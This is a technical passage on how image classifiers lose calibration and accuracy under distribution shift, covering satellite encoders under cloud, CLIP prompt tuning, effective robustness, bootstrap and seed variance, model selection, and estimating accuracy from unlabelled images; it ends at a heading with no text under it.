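Pretrained models can still become badly overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into features. Eight came from models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven came from models pretrained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They froze each encoder and trained only a linear layer on top, using four datasets of land images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

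Without damage, the satellite encoders and the everyday ones were almost equal in accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and in ECE. Under cloud they separated.

| | No cloud | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ECE, everyday encoders | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The mean accuracy of all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at level 3 and 0.15 at level 5, where cloud covers the whole image. At that point there may be little left to recognise, so the encoders should give near-uniform probabilities, but their predictions stayed confident.

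Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' confidence stayed nearly the same when cloud appeared because their features changed less, which gave the linear layer on top nearly the same input. Encoders whose features changed less tended to have larger calibration errors. This is a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but little overconfidence. The two groups of encoders also differ in network design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause.

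Tuning the temperatures, each fitted on 400 undamaged images, did not reduce the average calibration error (ECE). At cloud level 3, the ECE after tuning rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the everyday encoders.

At level 3, tuning lowered the mean NLL of the 16 encoders by 0.20 nats, but almost all of this came from Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 3.28. The mean NLL of the other 15 rose by 0.004, and tuning improved half of the 16 encoders.

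Tuning can make calibration under cloud worse, as it did for Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 on undamaged images, at 0.064, and the lowest under cloud from level 2 onwards. Tuning raised its ECE at level 3 by 0.069, probably because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on undamaged images, which gave it some protection under cloud, and tuning removed that protection.

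Calibration on the original domain was a very poor guide to calibration under shift. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between undamaged images and cloud level 3, tau was 0.39 for the accuracy ranking and 0.07 for the ECE ranking.

Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions, as if sending those images to a person, raised the accuracy of the rest on undamaged images. This gain shrank to about zero as the damage grew, because many of the errors were among the confident predictions.

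An ensemble of five linear layers on each frozen encoder lowered the ECE at level 3 by an average of only 0.024, from about 0.33. This is weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks, because the five members share all their features and differ only in the last layer. In the 2019 benchmark, randomness in the last layer alone had also brought little benefit.

### New classes for a vision-language model

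CLIP can classify images into categories it was not specifically trained on. It turns the image and a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors, and applies a softmax to the similarities between the image vector and each text vector. Developers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which replaces the general words in the text with vectors learned from a few labelled images. The class names stay in the text, so the user can still add classes later.

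Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether calibration carries over to classes that the tuning did not cover. They split the classes of 11 datasets in two, tuned the prompts on 16 images for each class in the first half, and measured calibration on the second half. Within each dataset, the images in both halves come from the same source, so this is not a transfer test in the usual sense.

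Without prompt tuning, CLIP had a mean ECE of 4.43% on the new classes. The table shows the results for three prompt-tuning methods.

| Prompt tuning | No correction | Temperature scaling | Penalties during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 12.45% | 9.45% | 4.79% |
| MaPLe | 5.76% | 7.28% | 4.23% |
| KgCoOp | 3.71% | 5.18% | 3.33% |

Tuning with CoOp nearly tripled the calibration error and lowered accuracy on the new classes from about 74% to 68%, whereas KgCoOp slightly improved calibration.

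Sharifdeen and colleagues found that prompt-tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. No single temperature can correct both, because one fitted to underconfident predictions makes the model more confident everywhere. This could explain why scaling raised the error for MaPLe. However, scaling one model's logits cannot change its accuracy, and accuracy differs between the first two columns for all three methods (68.3% and 66.9% for CoOp). The columns must therefore come from separate tuning runs, which may account for some of the difference in ECE.

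Their own remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. For each image, let m be the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the wrong ones. The first penalty is

-α mean(m) + β var(m),

where α and β are positive constants. It rewards a large gap between the right class and its closest rival, and discourages gaps that vary widely between images. Used alone it can make new classes worse, because a large gap is harmful when the top-ranked class is wrong. The second penalty therefore keeps the mean and covariance of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so that the classes keep their relative positions.

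### Gaussian process layers after 2017

Two later studies tested Gaussian process last layers under larger shifts than a change of handwriting, with different results.

| | 2019 benchmark | 2026 satellite study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | four satellite datasets under cloud |
| Features | network trained together with the Gaussian process | frozen pretrained encoders |
| Kernel | RBF plus linear | linear |
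| Result under shift | no better than the other last-layer methods | about half the ECE of an ordinary linear layer under heavy cloud |
| Result on the original domain | not given as a number | ECE 0.108, against 0.036 for the linear layer |

The 2019 benchmark compared the Gaussian process with last-layer dropout and the Bayesian last layer. Those two methods' median NLLs on CIFAR-10 were within 0.04 of the ordinary network's, so the Gaussian process probably did no better than an ordinary network either. Ovadia and colleagues also found Gaussian processes hard to train on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and left them out of that comparison.

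The hybrid's training may have contributed, because it updated the network and the Gaussian process together on batches of 512 images. Ober and colleagues later found that joint training did clearly worse than freezing the network at about that batch size. The satellite study froze its encoders, which removes this possible cause of failure.

However, the satellite result does not confirm the idea behind the 2017 hybrids, which relied on a distance-based kernel. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a Matérn kernel, which also depends on distance, but got unstable results for several encoders, so they switched to a linear kernel, which does not. With a linear kernel, the spread of plausible scores grows in proportion to the scores. Larger features therefore do not push the confidence all the way to 1, whereas with an ordinary linear layer they would.

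The gain under cloud came with three times the calibration error on undamaged images. If that error came from underconfidence, which seems likely, the Gaussian process may simply have lowered confidence on all images. Deliberately setting the temperature too high would do the same with almost no extra computation. A useful control would be an ordinary linear layer with its temperature raised until its ECE on undamaged images also reached 0.108. If the Gaussian process still had the lower error under cloud, it would be providing a benefit that adjusting a single temperature cannot.

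## Telling robustness apart from better overall performance and from chance

A classifier's score can drop less than other classifiers' scores under dataset shift even if it is no better at handling unfamiliar images. Its score may have been low to begin with, leaving less room to fall, or the difference may come from chance in the test images or the training run. A model can also score higher than others on a new domain because it scores higher on every domain.

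Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained network designs on many original domains and tested them on new ones. The table gives the average error rates of five of the designs.

| Network | Error, original domain | Error, new domains | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% | 26.3 |
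| Swin | 11.1% | 37.1% | 26.0 |
| ViT-B | 12.4% | 38.4% | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 40.6% | 28.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5% | 44.3% | 29.8 |

ViT-B has the smallest gap, but DeiT makes fewer errors on both the original and the new domains, so it is the better choice for almost any user. The gaps of the top three networks also differ by less than their standard errors of 0.6 points.

Ranking models by their new-domain score alone ignores how much accuracy each model lost. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new domain, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. To judge either model's robustness, a tester needs to know how far an ordinary model with the same starting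 accuracy would fall.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is performance on a new domain beyond what performance on the original domain would predict. Taori and colleagues define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) - β(acc_orig(f)),

where β(x) is the new-domain accuracy that ordinary models with an original accuracy of x usually reach. To estimate β, the tester needs many models:

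1. Collect models that trained on the original domain without any special method for robustness. Taori and colleagues used 78 for ImageNet.
2. Score every model on both test sets.
3. Convert each accuracy a to its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.
4. Plot the original accuracies against the new ones and fit a straight line.
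5. For the model of interest, read the predicted new accuracy off the line, convert it back to a percentage, and subtract it from the actual one.

The conversion helps because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can fit only part of the range. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(a/(1 - a)), which has much the same effect.

The line can fit the scores very closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to vision transformers. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

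| Original domain | New domain | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera sites | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. A developer who adds a robustness method and also trains the network for longer may therefore see a better score on the new domain and wrongly credit the method.

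Few of the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested were clearly above the line on natural shifts. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even they gained little. In one set of comparisons, the best were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. One of these was trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, but another network trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below the line.

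A method can also raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on the new domain. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the new-domain accuracy with the method minus the new-domain accuracy without it. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. On a test that scores each classifier on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist deliberate pixel changes were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network trained without the method.

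The 2017 digit test can't support this analysis because it included only two plain networks, and a line always passes exactly through two points.

### Difference, ratio and distance from the line

Papers also measure robustness by the difference between the two accuracies or by their ratio. The three measures can each pick a different winner. Suppose that ordinary models follow the line

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) - 0.6,

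and that a tester compares three models.

| Model | Original | New | Difference | Ratio | Line predicts | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 14% | **16** | 0.47 | 13.0% | +1.0 |
| Middling | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.71 | 47.0% | **+3.0** |
| Strong | 90% | 73% | 17 | **0.81** | 75.2% | -2.2 |

The weak model has the smallest difference, the strong model has the highest ratio, and the middling model is furthest above the line. A user who needs a classifier today should take the strong model, because it is right most often on the new domain. Someone looking for a training method to apply to other networks should be more interested in how the middling model was trained.

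The difference and the ratio both depend on overall accuracy, even for models that lie exactly on the line. At original accuracies of 30%, 70% and 90%, such models lose 17.0, 23.0 and 14.8 points, and their ratios are 0.43, 0.67 and 0.84. Any change that improves a model overall therefore tends to raise its ratio.

Dünkel and colleagues found a reversal of this kind among their generated pictures. By a measure based on the size of the drop, a DeiT3 transformer was more robust than a ConvNeXt network of similar size. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 93% to 79% as the shifts grew, while DeiT3's fell from 91% to 79%. After they subtracted the effect of a fitted line, ConvNeXt was more robust. Larger models also had smaller drops, but their higher original accuracy explained the improvement.

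Ponnock's *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a paper on vision transformers, reports the disagreement within a single experiment. Ponnock trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Some started with a pretrained teacher network's weights and were fine-tuned. Others started with random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which control how much the network uses each part of an image when processing the others. Ponnock measured robustness as the ratio of new to original accuracy, averaged over four new domains, and repeated the comparison using the distance from a line fitted to all 24 networks in the study. A positive gap means the fine-tuned network was more robust.

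| Training run | Gap in ratio | Gap in distance from the line (probit units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.058 | -0.018 |
| 2 | +0.032 | -0.012 |
| 3 | +0.018 | +0.053 |

The two measures give different winners in two of the three runs. Their correlations with training time also have opposite signs. Among 15 networks that copied attention maps, longer training correlated with greater robustness by the ratio (+0.98) but with less robustness by distance from the line (-0.56). Longer training raised accuracy on both kinds of image, which increases the ratio, but new-domain accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicted.

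The distances are also uncertain because all 24 networks had original accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, a narrow range for fitting a line. Ponnock added this check only at the final review.

Comparing models with equal original accuracy avoids the problem, because the difference, the ratio and the distance from the line then all rank models by new-domain accuracy alone. Ponnock saved each network every five passes through the data and so could match fine-tuned and copying networks at nearly equal accuracy. At about 88%, the highest accuracy both reached, the gaps in ratio were +0.004, -0.003 and +0.005. A tester can match models on original log likelihood in the same way.

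### Ensembles follow the same trend as single networks

Deep ensembles performed best under shift in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, but they also outperform their member networks on the original domain. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles do better on new domains than expected from their scores on the original domain. They plotted 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, then added ensembles of four networks each. The new domains included ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses ImageNet pictures.

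| Measure | Trend for single networks | Where ensembles fall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | close to a straight line | on the same line |
| NLL | clear, but less straight | on the same trend |
| Brier score | clear | on the same trend |
| ECE | little correlation between domains | no trend to compare with |

For accuracy, the lines fitted to single networks and to ensembles had coefficients within 1% of each other. Ensembles that mixed different network designs also followed the trend, as did methods such as dropout that approximate ensembles with less computation.

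Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

These results do not contradict the 2019 benchmark. An ensemble scores better on new domains than its members do, by about as much as a single network with the same original score would. Abe and colleagues accept that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard. An ensemble is therefore a dependable way to get a better classifier, but its smaller loss on a new domain isn't evidence that averaging gives special protection against shift.

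To run this check with log likelihood, the tester first tunes every model's temperature on the original domain. The tester then plots the log likelihoods of many single networks on the original and new domains and sees where the ensemble falls relative to them. Probits are unnecessary because log likelihood does not lie between 0 and 1.

### When there is no line

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a trend. Wenzel and colleagues drew 172 pairs of original and new domains from 36 datasets, trained more than 31,000 networks, and found four typical patterns.

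| Pattern in the plot | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Models that do better on the original domain also do better on the new one |
| Vertical line | Models with nearly the same original accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different new accuracies |
| Flat line near zero | Every model fails on the new domain, whatever its original accuracy |
| No clear trend | Original and new accuracy are almost unrelated |

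Only some of the pairs showed the rising line. Miller and colleagues had already found a vertical pattern in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task that leaves one hospital out of training. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

Wenzel and colleagues also asked which measurements best predict a network's accuracy on a new domain. Of the measurements taken on the original domain, accuracy was the best predictor. Accuracy on *other* new domains was better still, and it added information beyond the original accuracy. Testing on artificially corrupted images added little. A hospital group that wants to know how a classifier will do at a fourth site should therefore test it on labelled images from the second and third.

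Of the measures studied, calibration carried over worst to new domains. A network with low calibration error on the original domain did not reliably have low calibration error on the new one, which agrees with the rankings under cloud in the satellite study. Calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration on new domains better than calibration on clean original images did.

Higher original accuracy did not go systematically with lower new accuracy in any of the 172 pairs. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the two accuracies can be negatively correlated when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. They also prove a lower bound on the new-domain error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

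Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on data from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In training, one source had about four times the other's rate of positive labels, and the researchers reversed this ratio in the new test set. Across five training runs per dataset, the score on the original mixture did not predict the score on the reversed one. Five runs of one design cover only a narrow range of original scores, so this is weaker evidence than a plot of many designs. The score on the reversed mixture closely followed the strength of the reversal, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97. The same thing could happen with X-rays if one hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark and that hospital treats more of the sick patients.

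The trend can also weaken on an easy test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects onto unusual backgrounds and compared accuracy on these images with accuracy on ImageNet, both as probits, for only 14 classifiers. The correlation was 0.87 over all combinations of objects and backgrounds, 0.93 on the hardest matching of objects to backgrounds and 0.66 on the easiest.

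A tester should therefore plot the models before calculating any distance from a line. If the points are widely scattered, the distance mostly measures that scatter, so it is better to report the original and new scores side by side.

### Sampling error in the test images

If a classifier has accuracy a on N independent test images, the standard error of that accuracy is √(a(1 - a)/N). For the small hybrid in the digit test, this gives:

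| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 99.3% | 0.08 |
| ANOMNIST | 900 | 83.1% | 1.25 |
| Semeion | 1,593 | 32.0% | 1.17 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 27.6% | 0.28 |

At exactly 30% accuracy, the standard error on SVHN would also be 0.28 points.

Two classifiers that score the same images share much of this error, because a badly drawn digit hurts both. The gap between them depends only on images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on n_A images and B alone on n_B, the standard error of the gap is

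√(n_A + n_B - (n_A - n_B)²/N) / N.

The deeper plain network beat the deeper hybrid on ANOMNIST by 2.2 points, or about 20 images. If exactly one of the two was right on 60 images, the plain network on 40 and the hybrid on 20, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gap would probably be real. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one would have been right on about 193 images, and the standard error would be 1.5 points. We can't tell from the published accuracies which case is closer to the truth, so it is worth saving the results for each image.

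Log likelihood has no such simple formula, because the score for each image can take any value below zero. A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test images:

1. For each image, subtract model B's log likelihood from model A's.
2. Draw N images at random from the N in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn images.
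4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range excludes zero, chance in the choice of images is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error of the gap. For example, if each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 nats across 900 images and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.030 nats with pairing. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 0.094 nats.

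To compare *drops* in log likelihood, the tester also resamples the original domain's test images. Every model must be scored on the same draws, as Ponnock did when calculating intervals for the ratios.

Extreme errors make the intervals wide. The earlier model with ten errors at -50 nats among 1,000 images had a mean log likelihood of -0.551. A resample usually contains between 4 and 17 of those errors, so the interval runs from about -0.90 to -0.25. A narrow interval can also be misleading. If a model makes one such error in every 5,000 images, a test set of 900 will probably contain none, and resampling cannot reveal errors that are missing from the test set.

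The images must also be independent. In Li's experiment each photograph appeared in eight composite pictures, so the bootstrap resampled photographs instead of composites. The Semeion digits come from 80 writers, and a tester who knows which writer drew each digit should resample whole writers. One person drew every digit in ANOMNIST, so its standard error measures uncertainty only about how the classifier would do on more digits by that person.

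### Differences between training runs

A bootstrap over images treats the trained network as fixed. Training the same design again with another random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images, gives a different network. The two networks usually score almost the same on the original domain, but they may not on a new one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed training details that leave the ordinary test score intact, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which measure how a model handles particular changes that matter in practice. The stress test scores varied with the seed in every application. A shift that simply made the task harder would have lowered all the scores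 together.

The training data allow this. In the earlier example of cows that mostly stand on grass, one network may rely on the shape of the animal and another on the grass. Training favours neither, so the seed can determine which one a network uses.

A large test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. If a tester trains two designs five times each, and accuracy on the new domain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is 1.9 points, even if the sampling error from the images is only 0.28 points, as on SVHN. With one run of each design, it would be 4.2 points.

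The seed can also affect measured robustness by changing when training stops. Ponnock trained three attention-copying networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when its accuracy on the original domain levelled off. They stopped after 145, 220 and 290 passes through the data. Their original accuracies differed by up to 5.6 points and their robustness ratios by up to 0.041, while the bootstrap intervals for the ratios extended only about 0.014 on either side. When Ponnock trained all three for the full 300 passes, the ratios were 0.490, 0.490 and 0.485, and the gap to the fine-tuned networks shrank from 0.018–0.058 to 0.001–0.011.

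Averaging over seeds does not always remove the variation. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues still found large differences between designs after averaging ten runs of each. A tester should report every run as well as the average, because the user will deploy a single network.

### Choosing models on the new domain

Choosing settings or saved versions by their scores on the new domain makes the final score too high, partly through chance. Suppose a tester has 20 saved versions of a classifier that are equally good on digits like those in ANOMNIST, and keeps the one that scores best on the dataset's 900 images. With a standard error of 1.25 points and unrelated errors, that version will look about 2.3 points better than it is. Real saved versions make similar errors, so the bias would be smaller, but it grows with the number of versions. The rest of the bias comes from using labels that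 a developer would not have in real use.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it says how to choose between models. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, without any special method, it matched the best results on all the datasets. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes the three ways:

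- Hold back 20% of the images from each training domain and choose the model that scores best on them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average score on the domain left out.
- Choose on images from the test domain, which DomainBed calls an oracle because no real developer could do it.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a large gap between the results of models selected on the training domains and those of models selected on the test domain. Models that did well on held-out images from the training domains often did badly on images from the test domain. DomainBed recommends labeling results as "oracle" when the test domain was used for selection, and stating a policy that limits access to that domain. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the models were selected in the same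 way.

Wenzel and colleagues found that results on other new domains best predict performance on a new domain, which supports leaving out one training domain at a time. A tester who has three new domains can use one to make choices and keep the other two for the final scores. But this may not be enough when the shift is severe. Tan and colleagues tracked the score on the reversed mixture throughout training and found that it never came close to the score on the original mixture, so even choosing the version with the best score on the reversed mixture would not have given a good one.

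### Deciding in advance what counts as a drop

A tester with several measures, domains and seeds can nearly always find one comparison that favours a preferred model. Writing down the criterion before seeing the scores guards against this.

Li's study of backgrounds shows how to do this. It asks whether a test that is hard for some classifiers is also hard for others. Li cut out eight kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. A pairing gives each kind of object its own background, for example trucks on the sea. Half of a group of 40 ImageNet classifiers determined the hardest pairing, the one on which their average accuracy was lowest. The other half then took the test. Before scoring that half, Li fixed three conditions for saying that the difficulty carries over:

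1. Average accuracy on the hardest pairing is more than 3 points below the average over 200 random pairings.
2. The lower bound of this drop, the value that 95% of bootstrap resamples exceed, is also more than 3 points.
3. Fewer than 10 of the 200 random pairings come within 1 point of the same drop.

The margin in the first two conditions excludes drops that are real but too small to matter. The third condition excludes cases where many other pairings are just as hard.

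On the photographs that Li had used to find the pairing, accuracy dropped by 7.4 points, with a lower bound of 5.2. But the pairing was the hardest of 40,320 on those photographs, and the hardest of so many will look harder than it is. After allowing for the search, the lower bound was 1.3 points, below the margin, so Li did not count this result. On 1,600 new photographs, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2. Only two random pairings came within a point of that drop, and the result met all three conditions.

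The margin also affected a later check. Without airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the remaining pairing still lowered accuracy by 3.0 and 3.2 points on two sets of new photographs. Both drops had lower bounds above zero, so a test for any drop would have counted both. Neither bound reached 3 points, and Li reports the drops as too small to count.

Li's classifiers also show why a drop should be compared with overall performance. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of -0.80 on the new photographs. The hardest pairing lowered every classifier's score without clearly changing their order. In 79 of 91 pairs of classifiers, one reliably led the other across all combinations, and none of these leads reliably reversed on the hardest pairing.

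For a transfer test with log likelihood, the tester might decide beforehand that a hybrid counts as better on SVHN if its tuned log likelihood is at least 0.1 nats higher than the plain network's on average over five seeds, and if the paired interval excludes zero for at least four of them. A gain of 0.1 nats raises the typical probability of the correct class by about 10%. To claim that the hybrid is more robust, and not just better overall, the tester would also have to name the ordinary networks that define the trend and say how far above it the hybrid must be. The tester can still report analyses chosen after seeing the scores by labeling them, as Li does with a mark beside each one.

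## Estimating the drop when the new domain has no labels

A new domain often has no labels, so users cannot calculate a classifier's accuracy or log likelihood there. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence or entropy. These estimates tend to rank models well on artificially corrupted images but much less well on natural shifts.

### From confidence to an accuracy estimate

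The simplest estimate of accuracy on the new domain is the classifier's average confidence on the new images. This estimate equals the true accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the new domain, and is too high if the classifier is overconfident there. Temperature scaling helps only to the extent that the temperature still fits the new images.

Another method, difference of confidences, first measures the overconfidence on labelled validation images from the original domain and then subtracts it:

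estimated accuracy = new confidence - (original confidence - original accuracy),

where both confidences are averages. This is exact if the classifier is equally overconfident on both domains. Overconfidence usually grows with the shift, so the estimate still tends to be too high.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy by counting the unlabeled examples whose confidence exceeds a threshold instead of averaging confidence.

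1. Give each validation image a score, either its confidence or its negative entropy. A higher score means a more certain prediction.
2. Find the cut-off at which the share of validation images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them.
3. Apply the same cut-off to the new images. The share above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose ten validation images have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and the classifier gets eight of them right. The cut-off must leave eight images above it, so we can set it at 0.75. Ten images from the new domain have confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.44.

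| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the ten new confidences | 74.0% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.740 - (0.863 - 0.800) | 67.7% |
| ATC | 5 of 10 images above 0.75 | 50.0% |

Any cut-off between 0.70 and 0.80 fits the validation images equally well, but the ATC estimate ranges from 40% to 60% depending on which is used. With thousands of validation images, this range becomes very small.

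ATC's estimate is exact when the number of wrong predictions above the cut-off equals the number of right ones below it, so it does not require every prediction above the cut-off to be right. Step 2 makes the two numbers equal on the validation images, and the method relies on them staying equal after the shift.

With two classes, confidence and negative entropy rank images in the same order, so both versions of ATC give the same estimate. Temperature scaling also preserves that order, so it doesn't affect ATC. With more classes, the versions can differ, but usually not by much. In one comparison described below, their average errors were 8.45 and 8.48 percentage points.

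A calibrated classifier's NLL equals its mean entropy, so negative mean entropy estimates log likelihood, just as average confidence estimates accuracy. Both estimates can miss a drop. In the earlier example, model A's tuned entropy was the same on both domains, which implies no drop in log likelihood, but the true drop was 0.439 nats.

A single correction for all classes can also be too crude. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each predicted class, because a classifier trained on classes of uneven size tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. They tested this on two CIFAR sets whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and on skin lesion photographs from seven other collections. Of the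 197 shifts, 190 were artificial corruptions.

| Method | Average error, one correction | Average error, one per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after tuning the temperature | 7.33 points | 7.06 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after tuning the temperature | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The temperature makes average confidence match validation accuracy, instead of minimising NLL. Separate corrections did not solve the problem of changing class frequencies. When the test images came only from the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, these corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be of much use.

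### Two worlds with the same images

No method can recover accuracy from unlabelled images without an assumption about the shift. Suppose a tester has a classifier, labelled images from the original domain and unlabelled images from the new one. All of these could be identical in two worlds where the correct labels for the new images differ, so that the classifier is right on 90% of the new images in one world and 60% in the other. Any method would return the same estimate in both worlds, however many unlabelled images it used, so it would be wrong by at least 15 points in one of them.

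Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for the new domain. Every method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its developers state it.

The two worlds can both be realistic. Suppose 20% of a hospital's chest X-ray patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of these patients and 10% of the others, and the classifier predicts pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow. At a new site, 74% of X-rays show a shadow, compared with 26% at the hospital. The cause could be a pneumonia outbreak, which is label shift, or doctors referring anyone with a shadow to the site, which is covariate shift.

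| | Original hospital | Outbreak | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 20% | 80% | 52% |
| Pneumonia among X-rays with a shadow | 69% | 97% | 69% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 77% |

If the classifier was calibrated at the original hospital, its average confidence at the new site is 77%. That equals its accuracy in the clinic case but is 13 points below its accuracy in the outbreak case. The unlabelled X-rays cannot distinguish the two cases, but correct labels for about 20 of the X-rays with shadows usually would.

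*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift. One of them, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled original images of kinds more common in the new domain and computes the weighted accuracy. This works for the referral clinic, but it cannot work for new images unlike any in the original domain, because there are no similar labelled images to weight.

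The same limit applies to prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several plausible classes instead of one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two new domains that have identical images but need different cut-offs for their classes. A method without labels can cover both only by returning larger sets than one of them needs. They add that assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can make such methods workable by ruling out some of the possible domains.

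### Low entropy on wrong answers

The two-worlds problem is easiest to see when a classifier relies on a cue that stops working. A common task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell whether a person has blond hair. The blond people in the training images are mostly women and the dark-haired ones mostly men, so networks learn to use sex as a cue. Yu and colleagues report that networks tend to classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence.

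Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.98 to each of the 180 blond men in the test set and classifies 54 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 30%, but its mean entropy is only 0.098, where the maximum is 0.693. The estimated accuracy is 98% from average confidence and 100% from ATC with any cut-off below 0.98. The log likelihood is -2.74, far below the -0.693 of a uniform prediction, but the estimate from entropy is -0.098.

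### Results across 1,444 models

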